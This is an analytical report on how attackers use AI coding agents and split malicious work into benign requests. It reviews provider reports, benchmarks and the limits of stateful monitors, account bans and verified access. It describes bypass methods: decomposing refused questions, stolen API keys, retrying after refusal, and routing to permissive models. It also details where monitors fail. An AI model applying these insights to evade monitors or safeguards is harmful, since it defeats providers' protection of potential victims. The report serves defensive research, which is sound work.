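In the bulk-email operation, the user knew the email business well but seldom reviewed the code, and often told the agent little more than to do everything. The agent built a large platform, but the system meant to prove where the emails came from never worked during the recorded period, and one major email provider began to limit delivery. The agent spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. In another log, an agent helped a user try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

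These users described a result rather than collecting parts and joining them by hand. The agent wrote the code, ran it and tried to fix what failed. In two long sessions, an agent carried out more than 4,200 actions while its user supplied goals, login details and occasional hints. This is independent evidence that attackers can delegate long chains of work, which Anthropic's critics had doubted most in 2025. It also shows that an agent can do much of the assembly, although an unskilled user may not be able to tell when it has done this badly.

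The logs partly support the idea that making parts work together is harder than obtaining them. Agents have made combining them easier, but success against real targets still varied greatly. A French-speaking user with modest programming ability listed 9,180 internet hosts to attack through a publicly known flaw and obtained data from 54. That is less than 1%, but the user had apparently chosen targets mainly because they were exposed to the internet, and 54 break-ins are still serious.

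### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what misuse usually looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations.

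| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that sought help developing capabilities | 69% |
| Accounts that misused Claude Code | 80% |
| Techniques per account (median) | 16 |
| Accounts at medium risk or above, first six months | 33% |
| Accounts at medium risk or above, second six months | 56% |

Of the 574 accounts in the "developing capabilities" group, 560 sought help with malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most misuse therefore happened during preparation, when a provider sees code being written but may not see a victim. Piecewise assembly would also happen then, but Guru and colleagues did not record whether users had split up their requests.

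With a median of 16 techniques, a typical account in the study left many different signs for account-level defences to combine. However, Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Someone who requested a few ordinary functions and left would probably not have been banned, and would have been hard to classify anyway.

Counting techniques would also be a poor way to find the most dangerous users. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with an account's risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group connected the steps and let Claude carry them out.

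The study does not report what share of honest programmers who use Claude also use Claude Code. If most do, the 80% figure for Claude Code may be unremarkable. Accounts in the study that used the coding agent were no riskier than those that used only the chat service or connected their own software to the model.

The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret. Each risk score is the sum of three elements: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Detection and selection could explain all of it only if the chance of a riskier account entering the study, relative to a low-risk one, grew about 2.5-fold within a year. That is a large change, but possible for a company that was improving its safeguards. The study also found that attackers increasingly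 used Claude inside networks they had already entered, which suggests that some of the increase was real.

The study's finding on skill appears to conflict with Talos's, but the two groups measured different things. In the study, users' technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score, so it explained about 8% of the variation. Talos judged how well the finished tools worked, whereas a risk score can be high because a user intended serious harm or received a lot of help. Both findings could be true if agents let novices attempt dangerous work but the novices often do it badly.

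### Stolen keys and missing records

Account-level defences assume that an account is being used by its owner. This assumption can fail when someone steals an API key, a code that lets a customer's software use a model and charges the use to that customer. According to Anthropic's September report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took API keys from organisations they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

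In a separate case, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners. The attack is then recorded under an honest customer's account, where a long, innocent history can hide it. If the provider bans the account, it may punish the victim of the theft. But a sudden change in how someone uses a key could expose the thief. Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the misuse in either case.

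A provider may also have no records to examine. The same report describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service that retained no data, and the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban in May 2026. Its developer also set it up to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. The code for this looked ordinary, and Claude wrote much of it without being able to see its purpose, because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

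OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work, which can leave every provider with an incomplete record. Providers can fill some of these gaps by cooperating. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya that it might otherwise have missed.

### Who is missing from the reports

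All of this evidence comes from people whom a provider caught or who exposed their own files. The most successful piecewise assembly would involve ordinary requests from accounts that nobody connected, so it is the least likely to be reported.

Uneven detection could make divided work look much rarer than it is. Suppose 500 offenders divide their requests and 500 ask openly. If a provider catches 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, it will have 50 divided cases and 300 open ones. Divided work would then make up 14% of known cases, although half of all offenders had used it.

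The choice of which cases to publish can bias the figures the other way. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A clever method is more likely to be chosen than a crude request that Claude refused, so published reports may overstate how common divided work is among the offenders that providers catch. People outside the companies can't tell which bias is stronger.

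The providers also hold the conversations, choose which cases to report and judge their own safeguards. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models refused malicious requests and gave attackers nothing new, while Anthropic's account of an unprecedented AI-run attack also advertised its model's abilities. Admissions that embarrass a company, such as Anthropic's statement that its safeguards were less consistent against fragmented work, deserve more weight. Talos is independent of both companies, but its owner, Cisco, sells security products and benefits when customers distrust the safeguards built into models.

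No source gives the share of misuse that was split into individually benign requests. OpenAI's "meaningful share" refers to ambiguous requests of every kind, including translation and website design, and the company attached no number to it. To estimate the share, a provider would have to review a random sample of accounts, including those that no safeguard had flagged. This would take a lot of work. If 1 account in 10,000 were malicious, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten malicious accounts, and reviewers might still miss the users who had divided their work most carefully.

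## Tests of defences that follow a session or an account

Kothamasu and colleagues found that agents carry out many harmful tasks when given them in pieces, but they left defences to future work. Other researchers have tested safeguards that remember earlier requests, and their results range from nearly perfect to useless. Much of the difference comes from which honest users the researchers compared with the attackers.

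### How a defence with memory works

A monitor is a second AI system that reads the activity between a user and a model and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by what it reads and by when and how it scores the activity. One monitor might read only the latest message, while another rereads the whole conversation every time the model is about to act. Most of the monitors they tested were language models that wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then rated how suspicious the activity was on a scale from 1 to 10.

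When its score reaches a threshold, the monitor may refuse the request, end the session or alert a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more misuse but produces more false alarms. A provider can therefore run the monitor on activity it believes is honest and choose a threshold that produces no more alarms than its reviewers can handle. A monitor with memory also has to combine evidence. It can act on the highest single score, add up several moderate ones, or pass the stored requests to a language model to judge together.

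Timing matters because users keep whatever they received before the monitor raised an alarm. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor reading only requests can finish while the main model is still processing the latest one, so the user notices no delay. A monitor that also reads the answer has to hold it back until the check is complete, or the user may receive part of an answer that is later blocked.

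Memory adds computation mainly because the monitor has to reread what it stores, and the amount depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In a session of N messages with ℓ tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes N × ℓ tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes ℓ × N(N + 1)/2. For 100 messages of 200 tokens, the totals are 20,000 and about a million. Designers therefore have good reason to store less than the full history.

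### Choosing what to remember

| Type of memory | What it keeps | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | The most recent requests, up to a fixed number | Older evidence drops out |
| Store of suspicious requests | The requests with the highest individual scores, however old | A part that looks entirely ordinary may never enter the store |
| Running summary | A short account of the activity so far | It may omit a detail that becomes important later |
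| Explicit estimate of the goal | What the user seems to be building, or which parts they already have | A wrong early guess can distort later judgements |

Brown and colleagues place their work in a line of research that began mainly with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In a black-box attack, someone who can't inspect the classifier sends it pictures and uses the answers to work out how to fool it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for such attacks in sequences of queries instead of single ones. Feng and colleagues (2023) questioned the security of such defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Code is probably a harder case, because the pictures in a black-box attack are often near-copies of one another, whereas the parts of a program may have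 nothing obvious in common.

Brown and colleagues compared a rolling window of recent requests with a store of suspicious ones. The window held fewer than 100 requests, the most their classifier could read at once, and worked less well on long histories because the important requests had dropped out. The store held up to 30 requests and kept the most suspicious ones regardless of age. The store did better, but it depends on the harmful parts looking at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other requests.

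A summary can also mislead the model that reads it. Pramod and colleagues tried a design in which one part of the monitor summarised the conversation and another read the summary and gave the verdict. About a quarter of benign sessions received the highest possible suspicion score, so any threshold that caught misuse would also flag that quarter. A follow-up check attributed most of the problem to the summary's influence on the verdict.

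### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, was the first to test defences that follow each user of a language model across separate conversations. The researchers started with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge. GPT-4.1 rewrote these into 4,800 more dangerous candidates, which then had to pass three filters:

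- **Answerable.** Three capable models that were willing to respond had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 questions.
- **Refused.** Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet served as the test of whether a guarded model would refuse. This left 1,227.
- **Difficult.** Two weak models had to get the question wrong in at least four of five attempts. This left 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

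Only about 1% of the candidates became biology questions in the final set. The first filter accepts an answer as correct if the models agree on it, so a few of the answers could be wrong. But the questions seem to measure real ability. Across ten models, scores on them correlated at 0.94 with a general measure of biology skill, compared with 0.11 for the biology questions in WMDP.

The researchers then tried to get answers to the 50 biology questions from seven guarded models. They asked directly, used four kinds of jailbreak, and had a weak model ask smaller questions and work out the answer from the replies. The table shows how often each approach produced the correct answer.

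| Guarded model | Asked directly | Most successful jailbreak | Divided into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Dividing the question had its largest advantage over the most successful jailbreak on GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. It had no advantage on models that already answered most questions directly.

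GPT-5's rise of 49 percentage points overstates the misuse uplift. It scored low when asked directly because it refused, but someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the uplift over guessing is about 26 points. With only 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too small to explain the increase.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller biology questions. Its per-request refusals blocked the rest, a much higher share than the 1% to 3% of parts that most agents refused in DecompBench. Many of the biology questions were evidently not benign enough to pass.

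The two benchmarks also gave different results on whether dividing a task makes it easier. When Brown and colleagues divided questions that the model was willing to answer directly, accuracy fell, so the gain on refused questions came from getting information out of the stronger model. In DecompBench, dividing a task also seemed to help agents carry it out, perhaps because long tasks, unlike factual questions, benefit from a plan.

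### How well the detectors ranked users

Brown and colleagues measured their detectors by AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful items a detector catches against the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

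The harmful items were smaller questions derived from ones that guarded models refused. The harmless items were smaller questions derived from ordinary WMDP questions, which guarded models almost always answer. The researchers then tested the 8-billion-parameter safety filter Llama Guard 3 and a general model with 70 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUC without user history | AUC with user history |
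|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, untrained for this task | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Training the filter on a fifth of the examples raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.76. It was better at spotting jailbreaks, which contain an openly harmful request, with an AUC of 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

In the tests with user history, the researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The trained filter scored each request, and the 30 most suspicious went into a store. A model then judged the user from the stored requests. History improved AUC by 0.15 for the larger model but only 0.03 for the small one, which suggests that a monitor needs to be fairly capable to benefit from a longer record. Users who adapted to the defence could still weaken all the detectors.

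A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still miss most malicious users if the provider can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores of honest and malicious users follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector would catch about 21% of malicious users while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. With an AUC of 0.71, it would catch about 6% at the same false-alarm rate. The real score distributions may have a different shape, which would change these figures.

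The benchmark is good evidence that a user's history can help a defence, but much weaker evidence about malware. Its main tests use multiple-choice questions, so nobody had to write a program, join its parts or make it run. The "honest users" asked fragments of exam questions, which are very unlike the requests a developer makes at work. The defender could also link every request to the person who made it, even across sessions. That assumption is generous, because misuse has in some cases been spread over many accounts.

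### False alarms on single coding prompts

A detector for code can look almost perfect if the harmless prompts in its test are easy to classify. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges one coding prompt at a time. The system retrieves the three most similar examples from a collection of known risks, has a language model turn them into rules, and applies the rules to the new prompt.

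BlueCodeAgent achieved F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.99 on two sets of malicious coding prompts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious prompts caught, and 1 is perfect. But the harmless prompts in these tests were basic programming exercises, with few of the security, networking and encryption tasks that make dual-use code hard to judge.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows how a defence could refuse legitimate requests. The prompt asked for a program that encodes a file and requires a password. Two simpler safeguards treated this as ordinary programming. BlueCodeAgent refused after generating rules that classed the combination of encoding and password protection, and the lack of an explanation for wanting them, as signs of malice. The researchers present this as a success because the prompt came from the malicious set. But a developer of backup software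 could make the same request, and few programmers explain why a file needs a password.

Guo and colleagues give false-alarm counts only for a different task, deciding whether code contains a security flaw. Their test used 140 safe and 140 flawed pieces of code.

| Method | Safe code wrongly flagged, GPT-4o | Safe code wrongly flagged, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 83% | 39% |
| With generated rules | 86% | 44% |
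| With generated rules and a test run | 78% | 36% |

The rules helped both models find more real flaws but also increased false alarms. Running the code to check each suspected flaw reduced the false alarms, but took about 21 seconds per test. This check would be less useful against harmful software assembled from benign requests, because running code can show whether it has a flaw but not what someone means to do with it if it works.

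### Following one session

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on whole agent sessions. They used 582 harmful tasks, each already split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. A language model, Gemma 4, acted as the agent and simulated the results of its actions. They added unrelated harmless requests to some of the harmful sessions.

The table gives results for four monitors that ran on Gemma 4. For the last two columns, the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions. An alarm was "on time" if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the overall goal.

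| What the monitor read and judged | AUC | Harmful sessions flagged | First alarm on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of missed attacks from 22% to between 4% and 6%. A dedicated monitor can therefore detect a pattern that a coding agent might miss, as agents often did in MOSAIC-Bench. The two monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model, so repeated reading can take less compute.

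The monitor that judged only the latest message also did quite well, so the agent's individual actions must have looked suspicious in many of these sessions. This made the test easier than one made up entirely of requests that honest programmers routinely make.

Most badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm could let a provider act before the user had all the parts of the malware, but the same steps occur in honest work, and the provider would have less evidence to justify interrupting it. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same harmless sessions they used to measure false alarms. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share of timely alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

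The monitors also reacted to harmful language even when the agent refused to act on it. The researchers created versions of the harmful sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A provider may reasonably disagree, since a user whose harmful request is refused may try again.

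A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for most coding services, where nearly all sessions are benign. All the sessions in the test are synthetic, and language models labelled where the harm began. Two models that independently labelled the same 40 sessions chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. These labels affect the timing results but not the AUC figures.

### Looking across accounts

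Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to detect one person's work across several accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor first scores each request in the context of its conversation. The system then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares it with groups of earlier activity. If the request looks suspicious, or if its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious entries from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse.

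Comparing a request with a limited number of groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model also processes only a small share of the traffic, so there is almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests.

The researchers hid attacks in a stream of harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any harmful request in it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% and wrongly interrupted 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and each wrongly interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations. At that rate, either one would wrongly interrupt about 400 conversations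 in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones.

The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and malicious users of a real service are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. The comparison also made detection easier because the attacks were security exercises, while the harmless conversations came from published collections of programming and web tasks. Security work is easier to distinguish from general programming than a criminal is from a professional security tester.

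Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the system, with full access to its scores and groupings. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used the results to improve it. They also found that it caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because people often tried variations of the same one under different accounts. Related activity in other sessions made an alarm more likely, but a longer record of the current conversation helped only up to a point. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

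*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the provider has no reliable account information. The system compares each request with earlier requests from all users. It uses two encoders, which are models that produce embeddings. The researchers trained one to place requests that serve the same malicious goal close together, even when they concern different subjects. They left the other unchanged to help avoid flagging honest users just because they asked about a similar topic.

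TwinGate was trained and tested on 3.62 million requests, which included more than 8,600 malicious goals. It detected over 76% of the malicious goals it had not seen in training and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. These are among the best published results for a defence of this kind.

### When honest users want the same code

Four months later, Bowen Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate and several other defences under harder conditions. Sun had also led the earlier TwinGate study, so TwinGate's poor result did not come from a rival. The new test included honest requests for exactly the same functions that attackers needed. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

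| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the same functions refused |
|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Groups of similar requests, checked by a language model | 100% | 0% |
| Record of the functions supplied so far | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect record of functions supplied to all users combined | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

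The first three defences blocked essentially nothing at thresholds within the limits. At settings that met only the 1% limit, TwinGate refused between 43% and 63% of unrelated requests. The second row reports an adaptation of the system by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. The adaptation could use only requests, whereas the original system also read what the agents did, so the result does not fully represent it.

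The last two rows are theoretical comparisons that no provider could deploy. A defence with a perfect record of every function stopped all attacks, but only by refusing more than a fifth of the honest requests. A defence that also had a record of who was combining the answers stopped all attacks without refusing any honest requests. For this set of tasks, identifying which requests belonged together helped more than understanding each request perfectly.

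In the same study, AUC depended strongly on the choice of honest users. Five of the eight detectors distinguished requests for the relevant functions from ordinary traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. The researchers then tested whether the detectors could distinguish attackers from honest users who wanted the same functions. Several seemed to do this almost perfectly at first, but they were responding to an opening phrase that the researchers had accidentally left in all the honest requests. After the researchers removed the phrase, every detector had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing.

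Monitoring sometimes helps. On new kinds of task, with one honest request for each attack request, the running summary reduced the attackers' success on the first attempt to 40% and the record of functions reduced it to 65%, both within the limits on false alarms. Their advantage almost disappeared when honest requests became about 11 times as common. The practical value of these defences therefore depends on how many honest programmers request the same combination of functions, and nobody has published that figure for a real coding service.

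The defences did even worse when attackers could retry. In a setting chosen to favour the defences, one stopped every attack on the first attempt, but when attackers could try once more after a refusal, 98.9% succeeded. A provider would need some way to discourage repeated attempts, which depends partly on how it manages accounts.

### Tracking intent in coding agents

Several recent defences for chat models estimate the user's goal explicitly. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write down the user's likely purpose and decide whether to comply before it replies. *TRACE* (2026) looks for cues in the conversation and scores two competing hypotheses about the user. *THRD* (2026) judges whether the conversation as a whole has a malicious direction. It also checks the model's replies after the user has received them, so a warning affects the next turn.

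All three mainly address jailbreaks spread over a conversation, where the harmful purpose is expected to emerge as the conversation continues. In piecewise assembly that purpose may never emerge, particularly if the user starts a new session for each part.

Research on coding agents often uses "intent" to mean the agent's purpose rather than the user's. *EPISTEME* (2026) makes an agent declare the purpose of every tool call and compares the declaration with what the call did. This can expose an agent that deceives its user or makes a mistake, but not a malicious user whose agent does what it was told.

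The same limitation applies to defences against prompt injection, which treat the user's request as the legitimate goal. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a defence that stores a profile of what an agent is authorised to do and looks for departures from it. The defence caught 93.3% of the cases in which an injected instruction succeeded. However, only 97 of the 10,536 recorded runs were free of attacks, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in everyday use.

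*AgentTracer* (2026) reports that, in 100 runs without attacks, its system wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as contrary to the user's intent. If such errors were independent, a coding session with 100 steps would have about a 97% chance of containing at least one. The system limits the effect of these errors by flagging an injection only when it can trace the suspicious step to outside material. A monitor for malicious users would need a comparable second source of evidence, and the user's own requests may not provide it.

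Sun and colleagues ran the most relevant test of estimating a user's goal from coding requests. They gave a language model small sets of requests and asked it whether the answers would together complete a harmful task. Across 120 cases, its AUC was 0.76. To catch every harmful set, the model would also have had to flag 48.3% of the other sets. The model was given the right requests, so better linking of accounts would not have corrected these mistakes.

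No evaluation found so far reports how often intent tracking for misuse wrongly flags real developers in coding-agent sessions. Sun and colleagues provide partial evidence, because their unrelated traffic included 1.2 million entries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In their main test, the running summary wrongly blocked about 0.1% of the unrelated requests. But chatbot conversations are usually much shorter than coding sessions.

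*Wink* (2026) does use real coding sessions, but its classifiers detect agents' mistakes rather than malicious users. They ran on 10% of a coding service's daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions, and at least 80% of each classifier's alarms had to be correct. Classifying real sessions on this scale is therefore practical. The classifiers found mistakes in about 29% of sessions. Malicious users are far rarer, so meeting the same standard for them would be much harder.

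## Provider practice: account bans, verified access and their costs

The detectors tested so far can barely distinguish honest users from malicious ones when both request the same functions. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also monitor what accounts do over time, and for sensitive security work they check who the customer is.

### What the companies document

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safeguards ranging from usage rules and model training to enforcement while people use the model. Enforcement begins with single requests. Guru and colleagues report that real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. Anthropic has also expanded its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques most associated with high-risk accounts. A probe is a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activity instead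 of its text.

Besides finished malware, Anthropic intends to block Fable 5 from debugging malware and from helping programs evade security software. It admits that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited tasks, but it blocks these tasks because they help attackers much more. Such blocks can keep an attacker from getting the rarer parts of a harmful program, but not common parts such as an encryption routine.

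Other checks take place after the conversation. Anthropic lists "offline monitoring" among its safeguards, and Guru and colleagues say that automated systems and human investigators together found the 832 banned accounts in their study. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a suspected violator, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. A block does not by itself indicate a violation, according to the policy.

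OpenAI has said that it looks for patterns of behaviour, and its models can treat flagged users more strictly. OpenAI and Anthropic both share intelligence. Anthropic passes findings to authorities and other companies "where appropriate", and its September report included technical indicators that other organisations can search for. Critics had faulted its 2025 espionage report for lacking them.

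The documents therefore show that these safeguards exist and sometimes catch people who divide their work. It would be an inference to say that they usually do. Guru and colleagues describe improvements to the classifiers but don't give detection rates from before and after the changes.

Anthropic also says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. That case was distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but so may limited availability. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August, and Fable 5 came out only on 9 June and was unavailable for the second half of that month. The report would also omit any misuse that nobody detected.

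### Grouping and summarising conversations

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to find misuse that no single conversation reveals (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones, and has a model give each group a title and summary. It then arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "programming" and work down to much narrower topics.

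Clio protects privacy at several of these steps. The model is instructed to leave out identifying details, the system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the final summaries for private information. Analysts can then study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio identified the correct topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The test did not measure how well Clio detects malice. A good topic classifier would put a backup developer and a ransomware author in the same group if both asked about encryption.

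Grouping works better when offenders share a pattern. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. The accounts together broke the rules, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed them. The company also used Clio to check its classifiers, which had sometimes misclassified programming questions about security or networking as attempted hacking.

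A second method, hierarchical summarisation, follows an account more closely. One model summarises each interaction, and another reviews the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic developed the method for agents that operate a computer, where a harmless action can become abusive when repeated. Thousands of automated clicks on an advertisement, for example, may be fraud.

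This is better suited to detecting piecewise assembly than grouping by topic, because it can bring together requests on different subjects. It also saves reviewers from reading long agent sessions. But the summaries can mislead the model that reads them, as they did in the test by Pramod and colleagues.

### The records that monitoring needs

All of this requires the provider to keep records for some time. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Blocked to All Users* reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for data from customers of its Mythos-class models to help it study and stop jailbreaks. If someone requested the parts of a program over two months, a provider with a 30-day limit could lose the early requests before the last ones arrived, unless it had flagged them or kept a summary of them.

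A provider that keeps a longer record of requests would catch more misuse, but it would also hold more of other people's work. A coding agent may send the model large parts of a company's private software, and sometimes passwords that programmers have left in files. Storing this material makes the provider a more attractive target for thieves. Even a provider that handles the material responsibly gains information that its customers may have promised to keep confidential.

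Customers who pay for zero data retention avoid these risks. They used to be ineligible for relaxed security blocks, according to an earlier Anthropic application form, *Cyber Use Case*. Anthropic now lets organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models join the verification programme, provided they use the access internally.

That exemption lets a customer use unusually powerful tools without leaving a stored record, whereas greater risk usually brings closer monitoring. The company relies instead on what it knows about the customer. If someone stole such an account, investigators would have little to examine afterwards.

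Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible customers will store the data in cloud systems they control. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme requires by default, so only customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

### Verified access

By checking customers' identities, a provider can block risky work for the general public without refusing all the professionals who need it. OpenAI announced its version in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* in February 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* followed with Claude Opus 4.7 in April, as Helton recounts. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three.

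| Anthropic's tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test defences, and the tools for them | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

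An individual may have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Defense Access, organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication (which requires more than a password to log in) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

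Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two testers with relevant certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work, with confidential details removed if necessary. Organisations that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

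Approved users still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, among other things. Work for clients requires separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly.

Anthropic may also turn down an honest organisation. It considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

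OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This level gives them general models with safeguards adjusted for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes the company's newest cybersecurity model. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits researchers set for a test, which addresses a different risk from the risk of a user lying about having permission.

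According to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, both levels require identity checks, continuous monitoring and legally binding agreements. Since September 2026, users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves a login is genuine.

The two levels differ greatly in what they allow. In a test reported by it-daily, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced offensive work, the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, 57.3%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as lacking system-level cyber guardrails, but the 2% figure suggests the model's own training, or any remaining safeguards, still block nearly all such requests.

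### What identity can and cannot prove

Verified access lets a provider judge whether a user is a professional tester or a criminal using evidence from sources outside the conversation, such as a company register or an accreditation body. Without it, the provider has to guess from the request alone. The impossibility proof by Sun and colleagues does not cover this kind of independent evidence.

However, the provider needs to know what a person will do next, and the evidence only covers their identity and past. A certified tester could still attack a network without its owner's permission. Anthropic can confirm that a testing firm exists, but for each test it largely relies on the customer's promise that the owner has agreed.

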